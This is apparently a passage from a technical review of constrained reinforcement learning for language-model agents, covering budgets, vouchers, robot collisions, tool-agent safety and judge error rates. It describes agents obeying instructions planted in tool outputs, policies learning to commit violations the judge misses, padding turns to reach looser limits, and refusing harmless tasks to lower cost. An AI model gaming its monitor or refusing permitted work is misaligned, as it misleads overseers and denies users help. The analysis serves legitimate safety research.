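An attempt scores 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, minus any penalty for exceeding the budget. Two of the ten methods adjust that penalty with multipliers. Each budget has its own multiplier, because a shared one would let an agent exceed tight budgets and offset that by staying well under loose ones.

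The multiplier rises when more than 5% of attempts under its budget exceed that budget, and otherwise falls, but much more slowly. For the 9B model, it gains 0.057 per update if every attempt exceeds the budget and loses only 0.003 if none does. A multiplier of 0.5 would need 167 updates with no attempts over budget to return to zero, but training lasted only 120 updates. In practice, the multiplier acts more like a penalty that rises until it is high enough and then stays there.

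The table compares seven of the methods. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a method's rate of success within budget and the best method's rate at the same budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| Treatment of overspending | Average gap to the best method | Share of budgets where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier plus graded penalty | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| No reward over budget | 3.33 | 12.4% |
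| Smooth penalty that starts at the budget | 3.82 | 20.1% |
| Fixed reward of −1 over budget | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Multiplier alone | 7.46 | 3.1% |
| Attempt cut off at the budget | 7.56 | 6.6% |
| Graded penalty alone | 14.01 | 3.1% |

The multiplier and the graded penalty each did poorly alone, but using both gave the smallest gap. This fits the earlier argument for combining them, which was that the multiplier's penalty cancels out when every attempt in a group goes over budget, and the graded penalty barely discourages small violations.

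Giving no reward to attempts that went over budget came within half a point of the best method, and it has no settings to adjust. Under this rule, too, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt goes over budget, since they all score zero. But the rule doesn't reinforce successes that went over budget, whereas using the multiplier alone can.

Cutting attempts off at the budget during training worked less well than letting over-budget attempts finish and giving them no reward. When an agent continues past the budget, training can discourage the actions it takes there, as long as another attempt in the group succeeded within budget. If attempts are cut off, the agent never takes those actions and so can't learn from them.

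The fixed reward of −1 generally produced the highest compliance, meaning the share of attempts that ended within budget without a cutoff. Under this reward, a failure within budget scores higher than a success over budget, which probably makes the agent give up on some tasks it could have solved. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the agent goes over budget.

The agents learned ways to save steps, such as making more app calls per turn. With a budget of 10 steps, the 9B model made about 1.9 calls per turn when trained with three of the better methods, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32 steps. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn whatever its budget.

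Most of these comparisons use one training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the methods with new random seeds, three runs of the graded penalty differed by around ten points at intermediate budgets, and three of the smooth penalty differed by a few points. The 0.4-point gap between the top two rows is therefore meaningless. The 4.5-point gap between the combined method and the multiplier alone is more credible because it averages over eight experiments, though it could still be partly luck.

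Without retraining, the step-budget agents also kept much of their advantage on ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark with 3,116 scenarios. The researchers had given ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld, which made the transfer easier. No method stayed within budget every time, and a capped multiplier can't guarantee the 5% target, so Lamb and colleagues advise keeping a hard cutoff wherever a budget is strict.

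### Vouchers for unhappy customers

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents to handle the kind of disputes the delivery company Meituan faces over food that arrives cold, late or incomplete. Another language model plays the customer, who might be cooperative and flexible or might refuse to send a photo and demand a full refund. A dialogue lasts up to 15 rounds, and the agent can issue one voucher. The cost is again a resource, since vouchers cost money, and the limit is that at most 30% of dialogues may end up with a voucher.

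The reward adds the customer's final satisfaction to a score that a language-model judge gives each turn. A PID controller adjusts the multiplier on vouchers, and GRPO trains the agent on groups of four dialogues.

In the harder of two test settings, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model issued vouchers in 77.5% of dialogues. The agent trained with a multiplier issued them in 30.8%, just over the limit. Most of this reduction did not require the multiplier, since an agent trained with no penalty on vouchers issued them in 38.8% of dialogues. This is probably because the judge marks down compensation offered before the agent has established what went wrong.

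The rate was 34.5% with a simpler multiplier update, compared with 30.8% with PID control. This is weak evidence for PID, because the difference could easily be chance. Each rate comes from three runs of 80 simulated customers, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points even if all 240 dialogues are independent.

A fixed penalty cut vouchers to 24.6% but lowered satisfaction to 2.52 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.74 under PID. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that fixed penalties are too inflexible. But the fixed penalty was the only one of the three that met the 30% limit, and a somewhat smaller weight might have come closer to it. The agent with no penalty reached a satisfaction of only 2.60, which is odd because a limit on vouchers can't raise the highest achievable satisfaction. Some of PID's lead must therefore come from noise or from differences in how well training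 went.

Changing the limit gives better evidence for an adjusted multiplier. In training, an agent with a limit of 30% settled at a voucher rate of about 28%, and one with a limit of 20% settled at about 20%. Under the stricter limit, the penalty rose sharply a second time partway through training, when the agent started issuing more vouchers again. A designer using a fixed penalty would have had to find a new weight for each limit.

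In the easier test setting, which has a different mix of customer personalities, the 7B agent exceeded the limit, issuing vouchers in 34.6% of dialogues. A 14B agent stayed within the limit in both settings, at 27.5% and 28.7%, and its customers were more satisfied.

Three details of the method make it hard to say how well a more standard version would do:

- The formula combines reward and cost before normalising them, so a rising multiplier can also shrink the weight on satisfaction. No experiment tries separate normalisation.
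- As printed, the controller adds its three terms to the previous multiplier, whereas Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier afresh from them. The "proportional" term then accumulates like ordinary dual ascent, and the damping has to come from the "derivative" term.
- The penalty applies only to the turn that issues the voucher. In one of the published dialogues, the agent offers a voucher, the customer accepts, and the agent issues it on its next turn. By then the real decision has already been made, but the turn with the offer receives no penalty.

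A cost critic could help with the last of these by predicting the cost as soon as the agent makes the offer.

The conformal constrained policy optimization method described earlier also deals with a resource, in this case spending on language models. It leaves those models' weights unchanged, so it provides little evidence about constraining a language model's own behaviour.

### Robots that follow instructions

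Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. SafeVLA, from 2025, fine-tunes such a model with a Lagrangian limit on expected cost. The cost in these experiments is harm, mainly collisions, and an episode can last hundreds of steps.

*SafeDojo* compares SafeVLA with other methods on a simulated robot arm that has to complete tasks without touching obstacles. All the methods start from the same model, which was already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The table gives success rates when obstacles are close to the target object. "Safe" means the arm completed the task without a collision, and the last two columns cover only the longest tasks.

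| Training | Success | Safe success | Success, long tasks | Safe success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 49.0% | 31.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Constrained GRPO in a learned simulator | 64.5% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 34.0% |

SafeVLA completed about as many tasks as PPO, but fewer of its successes involved a collision (about 17%, compared with about 26% for PPO). This is reasonable evidence that a cost constraint can make a multi-step agent safer without making it less useful.

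The constrained GRPO method from *SafeDojo* had the most safe successes because it completed more tasks. About 17% of its successes also involved a collision, a share no lower than SafeVLA's.

On the longest tasks, neither constrained method had more safe successes than the model trained only on demonstrations. SafeVLA also completed fewer of these tasks than any other method in the table. When obstacles were placed differently from those in training, SafeVLA's safe success rate on long tasks was 19.0%, compared with 24.0% for demonstrations alone and 26.5% for constrained GRPO. These gaps are only a few points, so they don't show that constraints are harmful on long tasks, but the benefit in the overall average is missing there.

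Part of the reason may be that the cost signal gets worse on long tasks, where the network that predicts collisions for *SafeDojo* was least accurate, although still fairly accurate. The network predicts the chance of contact at every step, but training discards much of this detail by averaging the 16 highest predictions into one cost for the whole attempt, so every action shares the same penalty.

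An ablation on a single task gives little support for adjusting the multiplier. The adjusted multiplier, which started at 0.3, achieved 48% safe success, compared with 46% for the fixed one. The fixed version succeeded more often overall, 68% compared with 60%, but more of its successes involved collisions.

The starting value mattered much more. Safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier could fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a run that started at 0.6 and lasted 20 updates could not have fallen below 0.4. At the chosen checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.10 against a limit of 0.2. If the multiplier had settled with cost that far below the limit, it would be zero, so either the penalty had disappeared or training stopped before the multiplier settled. Either way, choosing a good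 starting value was much like tuning a fixed penalty.

The final method also worked on a physical robot, with 70% safe success across five tasks, though the number of trials was modest.

### Limits on average cost versus stricter methods

Critics of SafeVLA object that a limit on average cost still allows individual collisions. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone usually makes safety a soft objective, and proposes a filter that corrects unsafe movements while the robot is running. In *SafeDojo*'s comparison, adding this filter cut the share of successes that involved a collision from 25% to 12%. But it also cut the total success rate from 52.1% to 32.4%, so the robot had fewer successes without a collision. A filter might still be the right choice if a collision is much worse than an unfinished task.

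*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) keeps safety in training but changes what the critic predicts. The critic estimates how safe the robot will be at its worst future moment, rather than the total future cost, assuming the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. The prediction is negative if even the safest continuation leads to a violation.

This critic's prediction determines the training objective in each state. If it predicts that the robot can stay safe, training uses only the task reward, with no penalty. Otherwise, training leaves out the reward and adjusts the robot's action to raise the predicted safety. A robot can therefore learn to move quickly through open space without being penalized for risks that exist only near furniture.

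Tayal and Nambi report that, on average across five environments, their method had 57% less cumulative cost than SafeVLA and a task success rate 0.13 higher. These averages don't separate the effect of the new critic from the effect of switching between objectives. The method also depends on the critic's accuracy, since an unsafe state that the critic rates as safe gets no penalty.

Tayal and Nambi present their method as an alternative to Lagrangian training, but its weight on the safety objective works much like a Lagrange multiplier, rising when average cost per episode exceeds a budget and falling when cost is below it. Unlike a standard multiplier, this weight applies only in states that the critic rates as unsafe. The result is therefore better evidence against applying the same penalty in every state than against adjusting a penalty during training.

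### Tool-using agents with one combined reward

Agents that call software tools can also cause harm in the middle of an episode, for example by leaking private data or obeying instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output. None of these studies uses a multiplier to limit such actions.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train tool-using agents for safety with a single combined reward. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent make a plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then call a tool or refuse. The agent refuses by making a tool call that ends the task.

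For each task, GRPO samples four attempts, and a language-model judge compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, for a maximum of 3. It can earn up to 2 more points for correct formatting, and it loses points for turns longer than 400 tokens. The penalty for an 800-token turn is one point, the same as the difference between winning and losing one comparison on safety. These weights stay the same throughout training.

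The effects varied a lot between models. The table shows results before and after training. An attack counts as successful if the agent follows malicious instructions inserted into the user's prompt.

| Model | Harm score on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
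| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% |

Phi-4 became more useful and less safe. It had been refusing 43% of harmless tasks, so many developers might accept that trade-off, but nobody had decided beforehand how much extra harm was acceptable. With a separate cost for harm and a limit on that cost, the Lagrange multiplier would have risen once measured harm exceeded the limit.

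Some of the safety gains don't require training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the safety check and the refusal tool, its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92%, and its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. It also began refusing 19% of harmless tasks.

MOSAIC's safety scores could not serve as they are as the cost for updating a Lagrange multiplier. Comparing four attempts in pairs gives six comparisons, each worth exactly one point, so the group's average score is always 1.5, whether all four attempts are dangerous or all four are safe. Dual ascent requires a cost that rises as the agent becomes more harmful, such as the share of attempts that a judge labels unsafe.

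Agarwal and colleagues tried a judge that labels each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate, but they used those labels as the reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score was 0.14, compared with 0.09 for pairwise comparisons. This difference may be noise, since six repeated runs with pairwise comparisons gave harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15. The gap was clearer for attacks hidden in tool outputs, which succeeded 44% of the time with separate labels and 33% with comparisons. Developers might be able to use comparisons for the reward and separate labels for the cost, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test that combination.

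## What makes safety costs harder to constrain in long agent episodes?

Steps and vouchers are easy to count, and agents use them often. Harmful actions are much rarer, and sometimes there is only an imperfect automated judge to detect them. A long episode also contains many actions that could have led to the harm. The agent can avoid all of them by refusing to start.

### Rare violations

If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its episodes, a training batch of 128 episodes has a 28% chance of containing no violations. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 88%.

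With a limit of 0.1% and a learning rate of 1, a batch with no violations lowers the multiplier by 0.001. A batch with one violation has a measured rate of 0.78% and raises the multiplier by 0.0068, which cancels the decrease from about seven violation-free batches. The multiplier therefore drifts down and occasionally jumps up, even if the agent's true rate is exactly 0.1%.

The excesses are also so small that the multiplier may hardly move. In the step-budget experiments of Lamb and colleagues, the multiplier's learning rate was about 0.06, which suited a limit of 5%. If the limit were 0.1% and the agent broke the rule in 1% of episodes, the multiplier would rise by only about 0.065 over the 120 updates. A higher learning rate would raise the multiplier faster but would also make every jump larger.

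The policy learns little about cost when violations are rare. If 0.1% of episodes contain a violation, fewer than 1% of GRPO groups of eight contain one, and the cost advantages in all the other groups are zero.

Those rates are calculations, but violations can be about this rare in practice. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, found 27 safety violations in more than 2,000 episodes from five models.

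Larger batches reduce the noise, but slowly. Measuring a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 episodes, and measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes about 25,000. Collecting that many in batches of 128 would take about 195 batches, more than the whole 120-update run provides. Averaging over batches also makes the estimate lag behind the current policy, so Lamb and colleagues use the raw rate from each batch.

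Training on tasks that invite violations produces more violations. Agarwal and colleagues drew on about 2,000 such tasks, including harmful requests and instructions planted in tool outputs. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark of risky tasks, used a language-model judge to rate episodes that reached a point where harm was possible. The judge rated 49% to 73% of them unsafe, depending on the agent.

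Oversampling risky tasks biases the estimated harm rate upward, though. Suppose one real task in 400 is risky, and the agent causes harm on 40% of risky tasks and never on others, so its true harm rate is 0.1%. If half the training tasks are risky, the measured rate is 20%, and the multiplier will rise far too high. The engineer can correct this by multiplying the harm rate measured on risky tasks by their real share of tasks. With 64 risky episodes per batch, the standard error is about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for a batch of 128 episodes drawn from the real task mix.

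This correction requires knowing how common risky tasks are in real use. If one in 100 tasks is risky, the true rate is 0.4%. A separate limit for risky tasks, such as harm on at most 5% of them, can be set without knowing that share, but it doesn't show how often the deployed agent will cause harm.

### Short and long tasks under one limit

If every turn carries a 0.1% risk of a violation, a task of 5 turns has a 0.5% risk and a task of 111 turns has a 10.5% risk. When 90% of tasks are short and 10% are long, the average risk per task is 1.5%, so the agent meets a limit of 1.5% even though it breaks the rule in about one long task in ten. If the share of long tasks rises to 30% after deployment, the average becomes 3.5% without any change in the agent.

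This can happen even when dual ascent is working correctly. A single multiplier applies the same penalty to every violation, so training removes the violations that can be avoided by giving up the least reward, wherever they occur. The constraint causes the problem, as it does with averaging over prompts in Safe RLHF.

Lamb and colleagues gave each budget its own multiplier for a similar reason, and short and long tasks could likewise have separate limits. So far only arithmetic supports this, because none of their ten methods used a pooled multiplier for comparison.

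The engineer should group tasks by something fixed in advance, such as task type or the maximum number of turns. If the groups depended on the actual number of turns, the agent could add turns to move an episode into a group with a looser limit. Using a separate multiplier for each group also leaves less data for each multiplier. A group that makes up a tenth of a 128-episode batch has about 13 episodes, and at a violation rate of 1%, 88% of samples that size contain no violations.

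A limit on cost per turn lets the risk per task grow with the task's length. If each turn independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, a 500-turn task has a 39% chance of at least one. An agent can also lower its average cost per turn by adding harmless turns.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a separate multiplier for each state. This would be hard to apply to a language agent, because its state is the whole conversation so far and long conversations almost never repeat exactly. The multiplier would have to generalise from similar conversations.

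### When the judge is wrong

Suppose an automated judge flags 2% of safe episodes and the limit is 1%. Even an agent that never causes harm has a measured rate of 2%, so the multiplier rises until it reaches its cap. Han found the same problem with biased scores for single answers.

Missed violations have the opposite effect. If the judge flags a share $f$ of safe episodes and a share $s$ of unsafe ones, the measured rate equals the limit $d$ when the true rate is

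$$p = \frac{d - f}{s - f}$$

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested several judges on 5,219 recorded agent episodes. The table compares GLM-5.2, a general language model, with JEV, a much faster model that returns only scores and fixed-choice answers. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Benchmark | Median steps | Safe episodes flagged (GLM-5.2) | Unsafe episodes missed (GLM-5.2) | Safe episodes flagged (JEV) | Unsafe episodes missed (JEV) |
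|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 3 | 0.8% | 12% | 7.5% | 15% |
| ATBench500 | 5 | 2.1% | 23% | 12% | 1% |
| TraceSafe | 8 | 4.2% | 40% | 25% | 36% |
| MCPHunt | 12 | 2.1% | 69% | 17% | 31% |

MCPHunt tests whether agents carry sensitive data, such as passwords, from one tool to another. With GLM-5.2's error rates on this test, a 5% limit would let the true rate of such transfers settle at about 10%, and even a perfectly safe agent could not meet a 1% limit. With JEV's error rates, no agent could meet a limit below 17%.

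These figures exclude episodes for which the judge returned no valid verdict. On ATBench500, GLM-5.2 failed to return one for 28% of unsafe episodes but only 5% of safe ones. If the training software treated a missing verdict as zero cost, the share of unsafe episodes missed would rise from 23% to 44%.

GLM-5.2 missed more violations on the benchmarks with longer episodes, but those benchmarks also test different kinds of harm. Studies of judges that assess task success provide stronger evidence about length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of episodes but only 18–48% in the longest third. The paper cautions that length alone may not explain the drop.

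Other judges flag safe cases as violations. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents with long-term memory, a judge missed only one of 62 confidentiality breaches but flagged 12% of the safe cases.

Problems that the judge notices may also be missing from the recorded cost. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed 100 conversations with a deployed food-ordering agent and found 23 distinct defects, while the automated pass-or-fail check flagged none. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for errors such as a wrong cart, and the pass-or-fail check did not use its scores anyway. If that check supplied the cost, the Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero.

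A policy can also learn to commit the violations that the judge tends to miss. Suppose the judge catches 90% of one kind of violation and 10% of another, and the agent commits each in 2% of episodes. The measured rate is 2%, while the true rate is 4%. Training penalises the first kind nine times as heavily, so the agent may switch to the second. If it ends up committing only the second kind, in 4% of episodes, the measured rate falls to 0.4% but the true rate doesn't change. Wang and Gao tested their judges on recorded episodes, so the error rates they report don't measure how much worse a judge becomes when a policy trains against it.

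When a rule can be written exactly, software should check it directly. *Claw-Eval* compared a language-model judge with rules that matched forbidden tool calls, and the judge missed 12 of the 27 violations. When given the full server logs, it still missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

Ameur and colleagues recommend human review of randomly chosen episodes to check for harms that no rule can define. Dividing the judge's total error on the reviewed episodes by the known fraction reviewed gives an estimate of its total error on all episodes. In a partly simulated test with four agents, correcting the judge with one pair of error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points in the success rates. Random review reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points.

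When violations are rare, reviewers have to check many random episodes to estimate the violation rate precisely. At a true rate of 1%, they would have to check about 2,500 for a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and using a judge that misses 69% of violations barely reduces that number.

### Tracing a violation to an action

GRPO learns slowly from rare violations because it penalises every turn of an episode equally. If 0.1% of episodes contain a violation, it takes about 25,000 episodes to collect 25 violations. If each violation is a single harmful action in a 200-turn episode, training will have penalised 25 harmful turns and 4,975 harmless ones.

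Safety costs have one advantage over task rewards in long episodes, because we can often tell when the harm occurred. A rule that matches tool calls identifies the exact call, and Wang and Gao asked their language-model judges to cite the decisive steps. The training software can then record the cost at the turn where the harm occurred instead of at the end of the episode.

The action that caused the harm may have come long before the harm itself. If an agent opens a malicious email at turn 20 and leaks a password at turn 80, recording the cost at turn 80 does little to discourage opening the email. A good cost critic would predict a higher cost as soon as the agent had read the email.

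At 300 tokens per turn, those 60 turns contain 18,000 tokens, which is a long sequence over which to propagate a prediction token by token. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic with one output for whole turns and another for tokens. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for a response, and the token predictions only redistribute credit within that response. With the discount and trace parameter both at 0.95 per turn, the turn-level advantage uses roughly ten turns of observed data and relies on the critic beyond that.

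*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic's predictions changed mostly between turns and were fairly stable within them, which supports working at the level of turns.

On four agent benchmarks, VETTA had a higher success rate than GRPO, PPO and a version of PPO that works only with whole turns. A critic with two layers also did better than one with 28 on the two benchmarks where Chen and colleagues compared them, and it cut the critic's computing time by about 90%. If this holds for cost, a second critic would be much cheaper than a copy of the policy. (The spread they report comes from repeated tests of the same trained models, so training runs may vary more.)

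Other comparisons are less favourable to critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that PPO generally outperformed GRPO with small batches, but that GRPO matched or outperformed it with large ones. However, *T1* (2026), which trains terminal agents, used PPO because the attempts in a GRPO group often all failed on hard tasks, leaving nothing to learn from. The case for a critic is even stronger when violations are rare, because almost every group then has identical costs.

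*EVPO* (2026) uses explained variance to check whether a critic is useful. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the actual totals. The paper found that a critic helps when this number is positive and hurts when it is negative.

Rare costs make a negative explained variance likely. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a critic that always predicts zero has an explained variance of zero. A critic that wrongly predicts a 5% risk for a random half of the episodes, and zero for the rest, has an explained variance of about −0.6, so it adds noise. An engineer could monitor explained variance and ignore the cost critic while the value is negative.

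Turn-level credit is also possible without a trained critic. *TRACE* (2026) tracks how likely a frozen language model is to find the correct answer after each tool call, and credits the calls that raise this probability. It improved the average score on four search benchmarks from 29.5 to 34.0 with a small model and from 32.5 to 38.1 with a larger one. But it needs a short, known answer, which doesn't exist when the goal is to avoid harm.

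In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had the language model reassess its own steps after the episode. This raised success over GRPO by 7.7% on a shopping benchmark and 13.8% on household tasks. A similar method could estimate which step made a violation likely.

In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) correct individual turns directly. When a coding agent's turn breaks a rule, they insert a written hint before that turn and train the agent to act as it would have with the hint. GRPO alone never taught the agent to include a markdown table in its final message, because the agent never included one by chance. When hints were added to training, the agent included the table 85% of the time and solved as many coding problems as before.

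The results in all these studies concern task success, style or tool formats. They make a turn-level cost critic look feasible, but they don't show that one reduces harm.

### Lower cost through inaction

An agent that refuses every task never breaks a rule. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability $q$ and breaks a rule with probability $v$, while a refusal has no reward or cost. The attempt has an expected value of $q - \lambda v$, so refusing is the better choice once the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds $q/v$.

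For a short task with an 80% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of a violation, the expected penalty equals the expected reward at a multiplier of 160. For a long task with chances of 30% and 10.5%, the two are equal at a multiplier of about 2.9. At a multiplier of 10, the agent therefore still benefits from attempting short tasks but does better by refusing long ones.

A safer way of doing the long task would change this. If the agent could succeed 25% of the time with a 1% chance of a violation, attempting the task would be worthwhile up to a multiplier of 25. But the agent has to find that method during reinforcement learning, and it may learn to refuse the task first.

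Judge errors can push the agent towards refusal as well. If the judge flags 2% of safe attempts but never flags a refusal, the agent can meet a limit of 1% by refusing half its tasks. GRPO may be slow to reduce refusals, even after the multiplier falls. If the agent refuses 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain only refusals and provide no learning signal.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the extent to which reductions in harm came with reductions in helpfulness. After training, Phi-4 leaked private information in 32% of test episodes, down from 38%. But the leakage rate among its helpful responses fell only from 42% to 41%, and its average helpfulness declined. Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate among helpful responses fell more, from 48% to 37%, and the model became slightly more helpful.

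An agent can also appear safe because it fails before it can do harm. In *OpenAgentSafety*, 35–49% of tasks failed this early. Suppose an agent fails early in 40% of its tasks and acts unsafely in half the rest, for an overall unsafe rate of 30%. If training reduces early failures to 10%, the overall rate rises to 45%, even though the agent still acts unsafely in half the remaining tasks. An engineer should therefore also measure cost among only the episodes that reach a risky point.

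Capping the Lagrange multiplier limits the incentive to refuse but may leave the safety cost above the allowed level. With a cap of 1, refusing is better than attempting the task only if a violation is more likely than success.

*Claw-Eval*'s scoring rule gives zero to any episode with a violation. If an agent were trained on that score, refusing would never score higher than attempting the task, because a refusal also scores zero. But a violation wouldn't lower the agent's score on a task it was going to fail anyway.

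A second limit, on refusals of harmless tasks, targets the problem more directly. Han used such a limit for single answers. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks Agarwal and colleagues used, pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything that looks similar. An engineer could use such pairs to measure the refusal cost during training, but would first have to check the judge's errors on both kinds of task, since those errors could make the two limits conflict.
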